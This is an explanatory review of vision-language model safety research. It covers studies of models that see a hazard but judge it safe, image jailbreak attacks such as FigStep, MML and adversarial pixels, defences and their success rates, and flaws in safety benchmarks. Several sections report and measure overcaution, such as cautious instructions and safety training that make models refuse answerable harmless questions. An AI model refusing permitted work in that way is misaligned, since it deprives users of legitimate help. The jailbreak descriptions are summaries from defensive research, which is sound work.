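Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, tested what models see separately from how they judge it. They made 60 pairs of images that share a request and differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light that turns red. Each image and request is harmless alone, but one of the two combinations in each pair is dangerous. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B whether each combination was safe, and separately asked about the changed detail, such as whether the light was red.

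The three models judged a dangerous combination safe in 78 cases. In 61 of these, they answered the question about the detail correctly, so most of the failures happened after the model had seen the hazard.

To find out where the information got lost, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on the dangerous input, replaced some of its hidden states at one layer with those from the safe input, and measured how far the verdict moved:

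$$R = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{dangerous}}}{P_{\text{safe}} - P_{\text{dangerous}}}$$

Each $P$ is the probability that the model calls the combination safe. $R$ is 0 if the replacement has no effect and 1 if it changes the verdict completely. When the models judged both images in a pair correctly, the information moved through the network in three stages:

1. In the early layers, it was in the part of the input that represents the changed region. Patching this region gave an average $R$ of 0.34 to 0.57, depending on the model, while patching equally many random parts of the image gave at most 0.02.
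2. In the middle layers, it was in the text that follows the image. That text is the same for both images, so its hidden states could differ only because they had drawn on the image.
3. From a point 54 to 70 per cent of the way through the network, it was at the last position, where patching gave an $R$ of 0.91 to 0.96.

The last position got the information almost entirely from the text. At least 92 per cent of the difference between the two verdicts remained when that position could not draw on the image directly.

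In the cases where a model saw the hazard but called both images safe, it represented the changed region as strongly as in the successful cases. It mostly failed to pass that information on when judging safety: the hidden states of the text moved only 9 to 20 per cent as far towards "unsafe" as in successful cases. The corresponding movement was 75 to 85 per cent when the question was about the detail itself, so these models could pass the information on.

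An intervention by Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues supports this account. They increased the text's attention to the parts of the image that pushed it most strongly towards "unsafe". This corrected 32 of the 59 cases and raised the number of pairs judged correctly from 66 to 93 out of 180. A pair counted only if the model still called the safe image safe. Moving the threshold so that the models called more combinations unsafe corrected at most 18 of the 59 cases. A constant displacement therefore can't be the main cause for these hazards.

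The researchers also tested whether the models' hidden states distinguished safe from dangerous inputs correctly when their answers did not. A classifier trained on the hidden state at the last position separated the two kinds of input only about as well as the models' answers did. The hidden state therefore held no more accurate a verdict than the answers, at least in a form that a simple classifier can read.

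This counts against the idea that the models knew the combination was dangerous and called it safe anyway. But the experiment tested yes-or-no safety judgments, not refusals, and a model may judge a request harmful and still comply, as Lou and colleagues found with some reasoning models. Each explanation is therefore right for some failures. In the tests of pictured hazards on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and the three newer models, the evidence better fits a failure to judge the hazard as harmful.

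Neither explanation fits a harmful typed request with a blank image very well, because the model evidently recognises the harm when the text is sent without an image, and a blank image shows nothing new. Displacement explains that case better. The paired images can't fully test for displacement, because any shift caused simply by having an image would affect both members of a pair.

### Whether this applies to the largest models

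These experiments require access to hidden states, so outsiders can run them only on open models, which is why Xu and colleagues left out GPT-4V. Most of the evidence for displacement comes from models built on Vicuna in 2023, whose image training included few or no refusals.

The evidence on hazards that models detect but misjudge is more recent. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found the same three stages in all eight models they examined, which had between 3 and 32 billion parameters. Of the two models from 2026, Google's Gemma-4-26B detected 25 of the 32 hazards it misjudged, and Meta's Muse Glimmer detected 22 of 24. This makes it less likely that the problem is limited to old or very small models, but the largest commercial models may have had much more safety training with images.

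In *MUSE*, two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, refused openly harmful requests slightly more often when the requests were pictured than when they were typed. Images might still shift these models' hidden states without moving harmful requests below the refusal threshold, or training with images might have removed the shift. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

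Pairing harmless images with harmless requests is a more promising test for commercial models. Anyone with ordinary access could show a model the same image twice, asking once about the detail that makes the request dangerous and once whether the request is safe. The answers would show whether the model recognizes the detail but still misjudges the danger. Only the company with the weights could trace where in the model the information gets lost.

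## Defences and what they cost

The operator of a multimodal model can clean a picture file before the model receives it, use a vision encoder that small changes to the picture don't easily mislead, or have a separate program screen the picture and the request. Developers can also retrain the model or correct its hidden states while it is running, and another program can screen the finished answer.

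Cleaning images and using robust encoders defend against altered pixels. Screening works mainly against harmful requests written in pictures. Retraining can teach a model to refuse those requests, and it can restore refusals that training on images weakened. Instructions planted by a third party are harder to stop with any of these defences, because the instructions may contain nothing harmful to detect or refuse.

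### Adding noise and restoring the picture

Qi and colleagues tried to undo their own attack with an existing cleaning method called DiffPure. It starts by mixing random noise into the picture:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta$$

Here $x_0$ is the uploaded picture, $\eta$ is the noise, and $\alpha_t$ sets the proportions of picture and noise. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones, then reconstructs the picture. An adversarial perturbation depends on precise colour values, so the noise should disrupt it, and a diffusion model trained on ordinary pictures should not reproduce it.

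The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and three amounts of noise, given by the factor $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. They then repeated their automated test on MiniGPT-4, in which an ordinary picture led to toxic continuations 34.8 per cent of the time. With the attack images, the rates in per cent were:

| Limit on the change | Not cleaned | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16/255 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 37.5 | 48.1 |
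| ε = 32/255 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 32.7 | 36.1 |
| ε = 64/255 | 67.2 | 29.9 | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| No limit | 66.0 | 33.8 | 32.8 | 31.0 |

The middle setting brought all four rates to within three points of the rate for an ordinary picture. The least visible attack, at 16/255, had added 18.8 points, of which the weak setting removed only 3.8 and the strong setting only 5.5. Qi and colleagues describe all three settings as effective, which is too generous for this attack. An operator would have to choose a setting without knowing what kind of alteration to expect.

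These figures cover only toxic text. They don't measure how well a model can answer questions about a cleaned picture, and a reconstruction could easily change small details such as the digits on a receipt.

Cleaning an image can't protect against a harmful request written plainly in it, because the text is part of what the image shows and a good reconstruction keeps that text.

Qi and colleagues computed their attack images without taking the cleaning step into account. Their results therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, and they warn that it might fail against one who does. The failure of a weak attack is poor evidence of safety, as Carlini and colleagues showed with the early text attacks on Vicuna. Carlini and a colleague had already shown this for image classifiers in 2017, when they got past ten published methods of detecting adversarial images. In a convincing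 test, the attacker would know which defence is in use and could compute new images against it.

### Encoders that resist altered pixels

Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to altered pixels. At each step, the developer computes a change to a training picture that is meant to cause a wrong output, then adjusts the network to give the right output anyway.

Qi and colleagues doubt that this will work for multimodal models. They consider that it requires too much computation for networks of this size, and they point out that most such methods were designed for classifiers with a fixed list of answers. The methods also rely on the attacker making only small changes, but a jailbreaker doesn't have to keep the changes small.

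Retraining only the vision encoder reduces the first two problems, because the encoder is much smaller than the language model and its output is a set of vectors. One possible objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| f_\theta(x') - f_0(x) \right\|^2$$

where $f_0$ is the original encoder and $f_\theta$ the retrained one. The inner maximum finds the most damaging change within the limit $\varepsilon$. The outer minimum trains the new encoder to give the altered picture nearly the same vectors that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. The connector and the language model can then stay as they are.

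Training a robust encoder doesn't solve the third problem, because the training covers only changes up to $\varepsilon$. Robust encoders are therefore better at protecting honest users than at preventing jailbreaks. They also tend to be somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures, because an encoder that ignores small differences will miss some that matter.

### Screening requests and answers

A program can extract the text from a picture and run it through the filters that already check typed requests. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, December 2025), a comparison of attacks and defences, gives indirect evidence that this helps. *FigStep*'s pictures of text succeeded on 4.2 to 24.3 per cent of attempts with five commercial models, and on 28.3 to 51.3 per cent with five open ones. Jia and colleagues suggest that the open models lack strong text-reading filters. The commercial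 models may also have had more safety training with pictures, and outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

Text extraction can also reveal instructions planted by a third party. The Ghostcommit researchers' reviewing tool raised no false alarms on 30 harmless cases, but with so few cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10 per cent.

Other screens are classifiers, models trained to judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. Jia and colleagues tested 13 add-on defences on GPT-4o, including several such classifiers, against four attacks. Besides *FigStep*, these were CS-DJ, which surrounds the request with distracting images, MML, which disguises it, and HIMRD, which divides it between the picture and the typed text. An attack counted as successful only if the answer was harmful, responded to the request and gave a fair amount of detail. The table shows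 the success rates that remained with ten of the defences, in per cent:

| Defence | What it does | FigStep | CS-DJ | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.7 | 23.0 | 56.6 | 12.9 |
| AdaShield-S | adds a safety instruction | 1.3 | 9.1 | 37.9 | 1.4 |
| ECSO | has the model check itself using text alone | 8.3 | 13.2 | 27.5 | 5.7 |
| JailGuard | compares answers to varied copies of the input | 9.1 | 3.1 | 56.1 | 10.1 |
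| QGuard | classifies the request | 2.6 | 18.7 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | classifies the request | 9.4 | 21.6 | 55.7 | 1.3 |
| LlavaGuard | classifies the request | 9.2 | 21.4 | 56.3 | 12.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | classifies the request | 8.5 | 19.1 | 55.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | classifies the answer | 8.5 | 18.4 | 19.9 | 7.6 |
| ShieldLM | classifies the answer | 9.1 | 21.1 | 56.3 | 7.2 |
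| MLLM-Protector | classifies the answer and rewrites it if harmful | 4.6 | 14.9 | 0.3 | 3.7 |

No defence did well against all four attacks. Llama Guard 4 stopped nine in ten of the HIMRD attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but almost none of those using the other three attacks. QGuard and MLLM-Protector had the lowest average attack success rates, at just under 6 per cent, yet both let through most of the CS-DJ attempts that would have succeeded without a defence. The paper's text describes attack success rates under ShieldLM as consistently low, but its table shows that ShieldLM made almost no difference to MML's success rate.

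Combining screens would help only if they missed different attacks. Six of the 13 defences left MML within 1.2 points of its undefended rate, so an operator could run all six together and still gain very little against it.

Jia and colleagues do not report how many harmless requests each defence blocked, so QGuard's result on MML is hard to interpret. The classifier may have detected that the disguised requests were harmful, or it may reject most unusual inputs.

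False alarms matter because most requests to a public service are harmless. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 90 per cent of these but blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would block 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 92 per cent of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

Classifiers of this kind make such mistakes. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) noticed that Llama Guard marked some harmless answers as harmful. When Qi and colleagues had two classifiers judge toxicity in MiniGPT-4's answers to an ordinary picture, one flagged 34.8 per cent and the other 29.1 per cent.

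### Retraining with harmful and harmless pictures

VLGuard, a small training set by Zong and colleagues, has 2,000 images, 977 of them harmful, and about 3,000 instructions with answers that GPT-4 wrote. Each harmful image comes with one instruction and an explanation of why the image is harmful. Each harmless image comes with both a harmless instruction and a harmful one, so a model can't learn to judge a request by the image alone.

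The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard together with 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's own data. This took less than an hour on two data-centre graphics processors. They also tried VLGuard without the ordinary examples, and a text-only set of safety examples with them. The table gives the percentage of requests the model did not refuse, and its average score on ordinary image tasks:

| Further training | Pictured harmful requests | Typed harmful requests with an addition | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Image tasks |
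|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 78.3 | 91.2 | 61.4 |
| VLGuard alone | – | – | 41.6 | 61.6 |
| VLGuard and ordinary examples | 0.0 | 13.1 | 80.8 | 62.8 |
| Text-only safety set and ordinary examples | 87.0 | 8.9 | – | – |

The pictured requests came from *FigStep*. After training on VLGuard, no attack of this kind succeeded, and the model's score on image tasks did not fall. The main drawback was that the model refused more harmless requests, which that score does not measure. After training on VLGuard alone, it refused 58 per cent of them, up from 9 per cent. Adding ordinary examples reduced this to 19 per cent, and 5,000 text-only examples worked equally well. Lee and colleagues' models also became very cautious when VLGuard came last in their training.

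The safety training also worked on subjects outside the training set. Zong and colleagues removed everything related to privacy from a 500-image version of VLGuard, and the model trained on it still refused all the privacy-violating images in their test. The training gave less protection against altered pixels, which still made the retrained models more harmful, though not as harmful as the original models under the same attack.

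### Retraining on text alone

The text-only safety set made LLaVA refuse typed requests but barely affected pictured ones, which fits the earlier evidence that models learn to refuse in the forms their training covers. Chakraborty and colleagues got a very different result from text alone. They used unlearning, which makes harmful answers less likely as well as teaching refusals:

$$L = -0.5\,L_{\text{harmful}} + L_{\text{refusal}} + D_{\text{KL}}$$

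$L_{\text{harmful}}$ is the usual training loss on harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training raises this loss, which makes those answers less probable. $L_{\text{refusal}}$ makes a refusal to the same request more probable. $D_{\text{KL}}$ penalises the model for departing from its original predictions on ordinary questions.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the success rate of attacks that combine images and text fell from 75.7 to 7.5 per cent on one test and from 37.5 to 1.8 per cent on another. Accuracy on questions about pictures stayed at about 68 per cent. Answers to ordinary text questions, as scored by a model of human preferences, fell from 0.49 to 0.31. The drop was much smaller on LLaVA-1.6, from 1.25 to 1.20.

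Chakraborty and colleagues explain that every input ends up in the same language model, so changing what that model is likely to write should work whatever form the request takes. This could also be why Zong and colleagues' text-only set did poorly. It taught the model to refuse typed requests but didn't make the harmful answers themselves less likely.

They also conclude that training with images brings no benefit and takes about six times as long, roughly 14 hours against 2.2. They measured the training times, but the claim of no benefit is doubtful because their unlearning with images used only *FigStep*, a small set of pictures in a single style, while the text set covered many kinds of harm. When they trained LLaVA to refuse a more varied set of image attacks, attack success rates on the two tests fell to 7.9 and 6.8 per cent, close to the text-only results. However, the second test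 drew on the same collection of attacks as that training.

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) repeated the text-only method on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, using 1,500 harmful examples and 617 ordinary questions. The *FigStep* attack then succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on all three models. But they also made 90 pictures of text in 11 more varied styles, and report that these brought back up to 58 to 69 per cent of the harmful behaviour that training had suppressed.

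Elsewhere, the paper gives these pictures a success rate of 19.2 per cent before its own remedy is applied. The difference may come from the scoring. One of the paper's two scoring methods counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, even nonsense. In another experiment, that method gave 40.3 per cent where a classifier gave 13.9. On either figure, success against *FigStep* overstated how well the protection carried over to pictures.

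Their remedy limits unlearning to the parts of the network that most affect behaviour with the other kind of input. It reduced the varied pictures' success rate from 19.2 per cent to zero. The researchers still needed a small sample of harmful inputs of that kind to find those parts, so the method isn't quite text-only.

### Training on preferred answers

Developers can also use preference training with images. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides 93,258 training examples for this, built from about 32,000 images. Each example has an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Twelve models supplied the answers, and in most cases GPT-4V chose between them based on both harmlessness and helpfulness.

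One of their two training methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_0$ gives their probabilities under the original model, and $\pi_\theta$ gives them under the model in training. $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The other method, PPO, first trains a separate model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the main model's answers.

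The table shows the average attack success rate on a version of *MM-SafetyBench* and the scores on four tests of ordinary ability for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Training | Attack success | Objects in the picture (POPE) | General questions (VQAv2) | Reading text (TextVQA) | Photographs by blind people (VizWiz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.5 | 85.9 | 76.7 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| DPO, about 30,000 examples | 0.6 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 43.1 | 57.0 |
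| PPO, about 90,000 examples | 0.5 | 82.1 | 75.9 | 44.6 | 57.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that general ability did not decline significantly. This is fair for PPO on most tests, but DPO lowered the model's score by more than seven points on POPE, which tests whether the model can tell if a particular object is in the picture. The score on VizWiz may have improved because the model became more cautious, since that test includes many questions that can't be answered from the photograph.

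The training data contained few pictures of text because the researchers had excluded images with more than five words, but the success rate of attacks with written phrases still fell from 22.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent with DPO and to zero with PPO. Refusals can therefore extend to a kind of picture that is rare in the training data. Training on the text-only safety set of Zong and colleagues did not achieve this. However, the phrases in *MM-SafetyBench* are short, and longer requests written in pictures might be harder to defend against.

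The improvement is harder to judge on typed requests. Zhang and colleagues report that the original LLaVA complied with 98.1 per cent of the plain instructions in the AdvBench test, while Zong and colleagues measured 6.5 per cent for the same model. The difference must come from how they ran the model or scored its answers, and it is much larger than most of the effects either team attributes to training.

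### Corrections while the model is running

Hidden-state corrections act while a model processes a request and leave its weights unchanged. The simplest kind adds a fixed vector that moves every request towards refusal, while the ACL 2025 method by Liu, Shang and colleagues computes a separate correction for each request. A related method, HiddenDetect, measures how similar the hidden states are to a refusal direction without changing them, so that an operator can block suspicious requests. CoCa compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without a safety instruction and adjusts them according to the difference.

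These methods suit cases in which the model can still refuse harmful requests but a picture makes it less likely to. They don't require retraining, and an operator can adjust their strength at any time. But the operator needs access to the model's internals, or at least its word probabilities, and methods that compare two versions of an input have to run the model more than once.

A stronger correction can also make a model refuse harmless questions. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, measured this on ordinary questions about pictures, using models they had already told to be cautious. Adding a refusal direction to Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states raised the share of VQA-v2 questions it declined from 32 to 45 per cent and lowered its accuracy from 63 to 51 per cent.

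*OmniSafeBench-MM* compares VLGuard, which retrains the model, with CoCa, which applies a correction at run time, both on LLaVA-1.5. Each defence reduced the success rate of the *FigStep* attack from 15.5 per cent to zero. The success rate of HIMRD fell from 20.2 per cent to 1.2 with VLGuard and 0.3 with CoCa. CS-DJ never succeeded even without a defence, so it does not test either one. LLaVA-1.5 is probably too weak to follow such a complicated input.

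Jia and colleagues also report that VLGuard made the model slightly more vulnerable to MML, and suggest that safety training can create new weaknesses. MML's success rate rose from 0.67 to 1.13 per cent according to their table, but from 0.93 to 1.73 per cent according to their text. The rates in the table would fit 10 and 17 successes in 1,500 attempts each, and that difference is too small to support their conclusion.

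### Refusing questions the model could answer

A cautious system prompt is one of the easiest defences to add, and AdaShield-S, which works in a similar way, did better than most of the classifiers on GPT-4o. In August 2026, Gupta and Chakraborty showed that such an instruction can have drawbacks. They gave three models 2,000 harmless questions from each of three standard tests, first normally and then with an instruction to abstain unless the answer was clearly visible.

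Without the instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question. With it, the model declined 32 per cent of the questions from VQA-v2, 28 per cent from GQA and 56 per cent from POPE. Phi-3-Vision's refusal rates rose from 4–7 per cent to 36–44 per cent. LLaVA-1.6 changed least, declining at most 13 per cent.

Some of these refusals followed the instruction. Qwen3-VL had answered that some animals lived in a zoo, but with the instruction it replied that this was not visible. Other refusals were wrong. Phi-3-Vision had correctly called a bench brown, but with the instruction it apologised and said it couldn't assist.

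Gupta and Chakraborty argue that the models still held the answers internally and that the instruction only suppressed them. In one test, they blurred the pictures and measured how much this changed the model's score for the first word of its reply. The picture still affected that score when the model declined to answer. But the first word is then part of the refusal, so the test shows that the picture influenced the refusal, not necessarily that the model had the answer.

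Their intervention is better evidence. They subtracted the refusal direction from the hidden states while leaving the cautious instruction in place. The table gives the percentage of right and wrong answers before and after:

| Model and test | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-v2 | 63 | 81 | 5 | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GQA | 53 | 63 | 19 | 32 |
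| Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | 41 | 68 | 3 | 33 |
| Phi-3-Vision, VQA-v2 | 34 | 39 | 22 | 28 |
| Phi-3-Vision, GQA | 33 | 45 | 27 | 25 |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 55 | 85 | 9 | 5 |

On VQA-v2, Qwen3-VL's share of right answers rose by 18 points and its share of wrong answers by only 5, so it had evidently been declining to answer many questions it could get right. The result is even clearer for Phi-3-Vision on POPE, where right answers rose by 30 points and wrong answers fell.

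Qwen3-VL's result on POPE doesn't support the same conclusion. When the model's caution was removed, it refused less often, and its right answers rose by 27 points and its wrong ones by 30. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would have done about as well. Much of the model's caution here may have been justified.

The experiment used harmless questions and an instruction about uncertainty, so it doesn't measure how often safety training makes models refuse harmless requests. It shows that a refusal is weak evidence that a model can't see the answer. An operator who adds a cautious instruction should therefore test it on ordinary questions as well as attacks, and count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

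## What image safety tests measure and miss

The success rates in safety tests depend partly on how many tries researchers give each request, which replies they count as harmful, and who or what judges the replies.

### Tries, warnings and unread pictures

Suppose a model fails on 20 per cent of single tries, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that it fails at least once in five tries is

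$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

A study that allows one attempt per request would report an attack success rate of 20 per cent for this model. A study that allows five, as *FigStep* did, would report 67 per cent if the attempts were independent, but attempts at the same request rarely are. If the attack always succeeds on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest, five attempts still give 20 per cent. As long as each request has its own fixed success rate, the five-attempt figure lies between 20 and 67 per cent.

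Both counts are valid, the single-try rate for a request sent once and the other for an attacker who keeps trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the stricter count for attacks spread over a conversation, under which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that fails once in a hundred tries on average has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in a hundred attempts.

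The definition of a safe reply matters as much. *VLSBench* counts a reply as safe if the model refuses or warns about the danger. By that rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the safest of 14 models, at 49.8 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 21.4 per cent. But nearly all of Gemini's safe replies were warnings. If only refusals counted, GPT-4o would score 5.2 per cent and Gemini 1.3 per cent.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a stricter rule for typed requests. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose, then gave details on making an injection safer. Anthropic's grading flagged many replies of this kind for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. These replies might well have passed as warnings under the rule in *VLSBench*.

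A model that can't read a picture may also look safe. In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful requests written in pictures, one model reads all of them and helps with 30, while a second reads only 40 and helps with 20. The second has the lower success rate, but it helped with half of the requests it understood. Wang and colleagues calculated their second success rate, which excludes misunderstood inputs, to avoid mistaking poor reading for safety. The ordinary rate still describes how the second model behaves today, but an update that improved its reading could make it much less safe.

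A broken model can still get a high safety score. When the *VLSBench* researchers applied Chakraborty and colleagues' text-only unlearning to LLaVA-1.5-7B, its safe rate on *FigStep*'s questions rose to 99.8 per cent. But the same model kept repeating itself on two tests of general ability and scored zero on both. Chakraborty and colleagues had not seen this failure on questions about pictures, so the way the later team carried out the training may have caused it.

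### Human and model judges

A person can tell whether an answer would actually help someone do harm, but reading takes time. *MMJailBench* produced 261,120 answers. At 30 seconds each, one reader would need about 2,180 hours, or a working year. Most researchers therefore have a language model judge the answers, and some check a sample by hand.

Let $p$ be the true share of harmful answers. If the judge catches a share $t$ of the harmful ones and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the reported rate is

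$$t\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose a judge flags 90 per cent of harmful answers ($t = 0.9$) and 3 per cent of harmless ones ($f = 0.03$). A model that gives harmful answers half the time then gets a reported rate of 46.5 per cent, which is close to the true rate. A model with a true rate of 2 per cent gets a reported rate of 4.7 per cent, more than double. A judge that is accurate enough to rank models that often give harmful answers can therefore be too inaccurate to compare models that rarely do.

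Judges also disagree. *VLSBench* used two models, Llama Guard 3 Vision and GPT-4o, to judge whether the image-question pairs in four older test sets were unsafe. In HarmBench's multimodal set, Llama Guard rated 30.9 per cent of the pairs unsafe and GPT-4o 56.4 per cent. The judges were rating requests, not answers, but a disagreement that large is reason for caution when comparing rates from papers that used different judges.

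For some tests, the judge has to see the picture. Advice on using "this equipment" for quick results looks innocent unless the judge knows that the picture shows drugs and syringes. The *VLSBench* researchers chose GPT-4o as their main judge because they found it better at such cases. However, GPT-4o had also rewritten the questions and filtered the pairs. It was also one of the models under test, as GPT-5 was in *MMJailBench*.

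### When the typed question gives the harm away

Chakraborty and colleagues found that safety training on text alone worked about as well as training with images, or better. This is surprising if safety depends on understanding pictures. The *VLSBench* researchers, whose paper appeared at the ACL conference in 2025, suspected that the tests were responsible for the result. If a picture shows a gambling scene and the typed question asks how to set up a gambling site, a model can refuse without looking at the picture.

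They call this visual safety information leakage. A pair leaks if a judge calls it unsafe and would also call the typed question unsafe on its own. The table shows the share of pairs that each judge called unsafe, and the share where it also called the question alone unsafe, in per cent:

| Test set | Llama Guard, pair | Llama Guard, also question alone | GPT-4o, pair | GPT-4o, also question alone |
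|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench (*FigStep*'s questions) | 54.8 | 54.4 | 75.2 | 70.2 |
| JailbreakV, plain requests | 65.4 | 65.0 | 89.6 | 86.1 |
| HarmBench, multimodal | 30.9 | 30.0 | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| VLSafe | 91.4 | 91.1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

Each judge could recognise more than nine in ten of the unsafe pairs from the question alone. A judge that made little use of the pictures would produce the same pattern, which may partly explain why Llama Guard's two columns are so close. GPT-4o found somewhat more pairs in which the picture made a difference, but still not many.

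The first row needs a qualification because the original *FigStep* attack put the harmful question only in the picture, whereas the *VLSBench* examples from the same set also repeat it in typed text. The leakage therefore comes from how *VLSBench* used the set and doesn't undermine *FigStep*'s 2023 results.

Two findings about text-only safety training contradict each other. Zong and colleagues found that LLaVA still answered 87 per cent of *FigStep*'s pictured requests after training on a text-only safety set. In *VLSBench*, text-only training brought the same model to a safe rate of 96.4 per cent on *FigStep*'s questions. The two teams used different training data and scoring, but the simplest explanation, and probably the right one, is that the second model could read the harmful question in the typed text.

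### Questions that reveal nothing

To make a test without leakage, the researchers built 2,241 image-question pairs in six categories: violence, illegal activity, self-harm, erotic content, hate and privacy. Language models first wrote harmful questions, either from a list of dangerous objects and situations or from existing pictures. GPT-4o then rewrote each question so that it no longer revealed the danger, and discarded rewrites that still revealed it or had lost their meaning.

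An image generator produced about 63 per cent of the pictures, and the rest came from existing collections. Another model checked each generated picture against its description, in up to three rounds. GPT-4o removed pairs that didn't match or seemed safe, and people reviewed what remained.

The scores were low. These are the safe rates for seven of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Refusals | Warnings | Total |
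|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.1 | 12.7 | 13.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 2.8 | 18.6 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.2 | 16.2 | 21.4 |
| QVQ-72B-Preview | 2.0 | 21.2 | 23.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 11.0 | 15.3 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.3 | 48.4 | 49.8 |

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. GPT-4o, used as a filter, had kept these pairs because it classified them as harmful, yet as an assistant it answered almost four in five of them without a warning. Although its instructions differed between the two roles, the result resembles cases in which a model identifies a hazard when asked about it but otherwise fails to account for it.

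The researchers then compared ways of making LLaVA-1.5-7B safer. The table sets its safe rates on three older tests beside those on the new one:

| Safety training | SafeBench | VLSafe | JailbreakV | *VLSBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 25.3 | 51.1 | 6.6 |
| Text-only examples | 96.4 | 99.6 | 95.8 | 14.0 |
| Text-only preferences | 90.6 | 98.0 | 90.1 | 14.0 |
| VLGuard (images and text) | 99.2 | 96.0 | 81.9 | 21.3 |
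| SPA-VL, DPO (images and text) | 96.6 | 99.9 | 97.1 | 27.0 |
| SPA-VL, PPO (images and text) | 96.4 | 99.7 | 88.0 | 35.5 |

Text-only training did about as well as training with images on the older tests. On *VLSBench* it did worse than training with images, though every method did badly. Part of the drop on *VLSBench* may come from a difference in scoring, since Llama Guard scored the older tests and GPT-4o scored *VLSBench*. This difference doesn't affect comparisons within a column.

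The researchers conclude that models need safety training with images once the leakage is gone. The results for LLaVA support this, but those for Qwen2-VL-7B support it less clearly. Training on text-only examples raised Qwen2-VL-7B's safe rate from 13.8 to 67.4 per cent, while training on VLGuard raised it to 78.4. Text alone therefore produced more than four-fifths of the improvement that VLGuard did. A more capable model may be able to apply what it learned from text to images, which would make the case for image training weaker than the LLaVA results suggest.

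Another possible explanation is general caution, which *VLSBench* can't rule out because it has no matching set of harmless pairs. A model that attached a warning to every reply would score 100 per cent. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt raised LLaVA's rate from 6.6 to 44.5 per cent on a sample of 500 pairs. Some of that increase must come from general caution, but measuring how much would require showing the model the same questions with harmless pictures.

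A smaller trial supports this. On 200 pairs, Qwen2-VL-7B had a safe rate of 16.0 per cent with the picture and 29.5 per cent without it. The model refused more often without the picture, even though removing it removed the danger. Many of the questions refer to something in the picture, so the model may have refused some of them only because the picture was missing.

Replacing the picture with a caption raised the same model's rate to 22.5 per cent but lowered InternVL2.5-8B's from 17.0 to 11.5 per cent. The paper's general conclusion that captions make models safer therefore holds for only one of the two multimodal models tested.

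### Harm that comes from a combination

In many *VLSBench* pairs, the picture shows something dangerous. In other cases, the picture and the question are each harmless, and the danger exists only when they are combined. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a fire paired with a question from someone who is very cold and wants to know the warmest spot to put their hands. A model that answers literally will tell the person to put their hands in the flames.

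None of the three risks in the 2024 survey covers this case. The pixels are unaltered, and the picture contains no writing. Damage to the original chatbot's refusals can't be the whole explanation either, because even a chatbot with perfect refusals ought to answer the typed question on its own. There may be no attacker, since the person asking is the one who gets burned. Filters that check the picture and the text separately would pass both, so the model or the filter has to work out what happens when the two are combined.

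SIUO, a test made of such cases, has only 167 pairs. The three researchers used it to compare two ways of training models against combined harm. One was Pragma-VL, an existing method with four stages, a corpus of about 123,000 annotated items and reinforcement learning. The other was their own simple training on 1,400 examples. They took 700 ordinary photographs and generated a harmless question for each, plus one that becomes dangerous only with the photograph. Their results, in per cent, were:

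| Model and training | Safe on SIUO | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no extra training | 26.3 | 0.2 |
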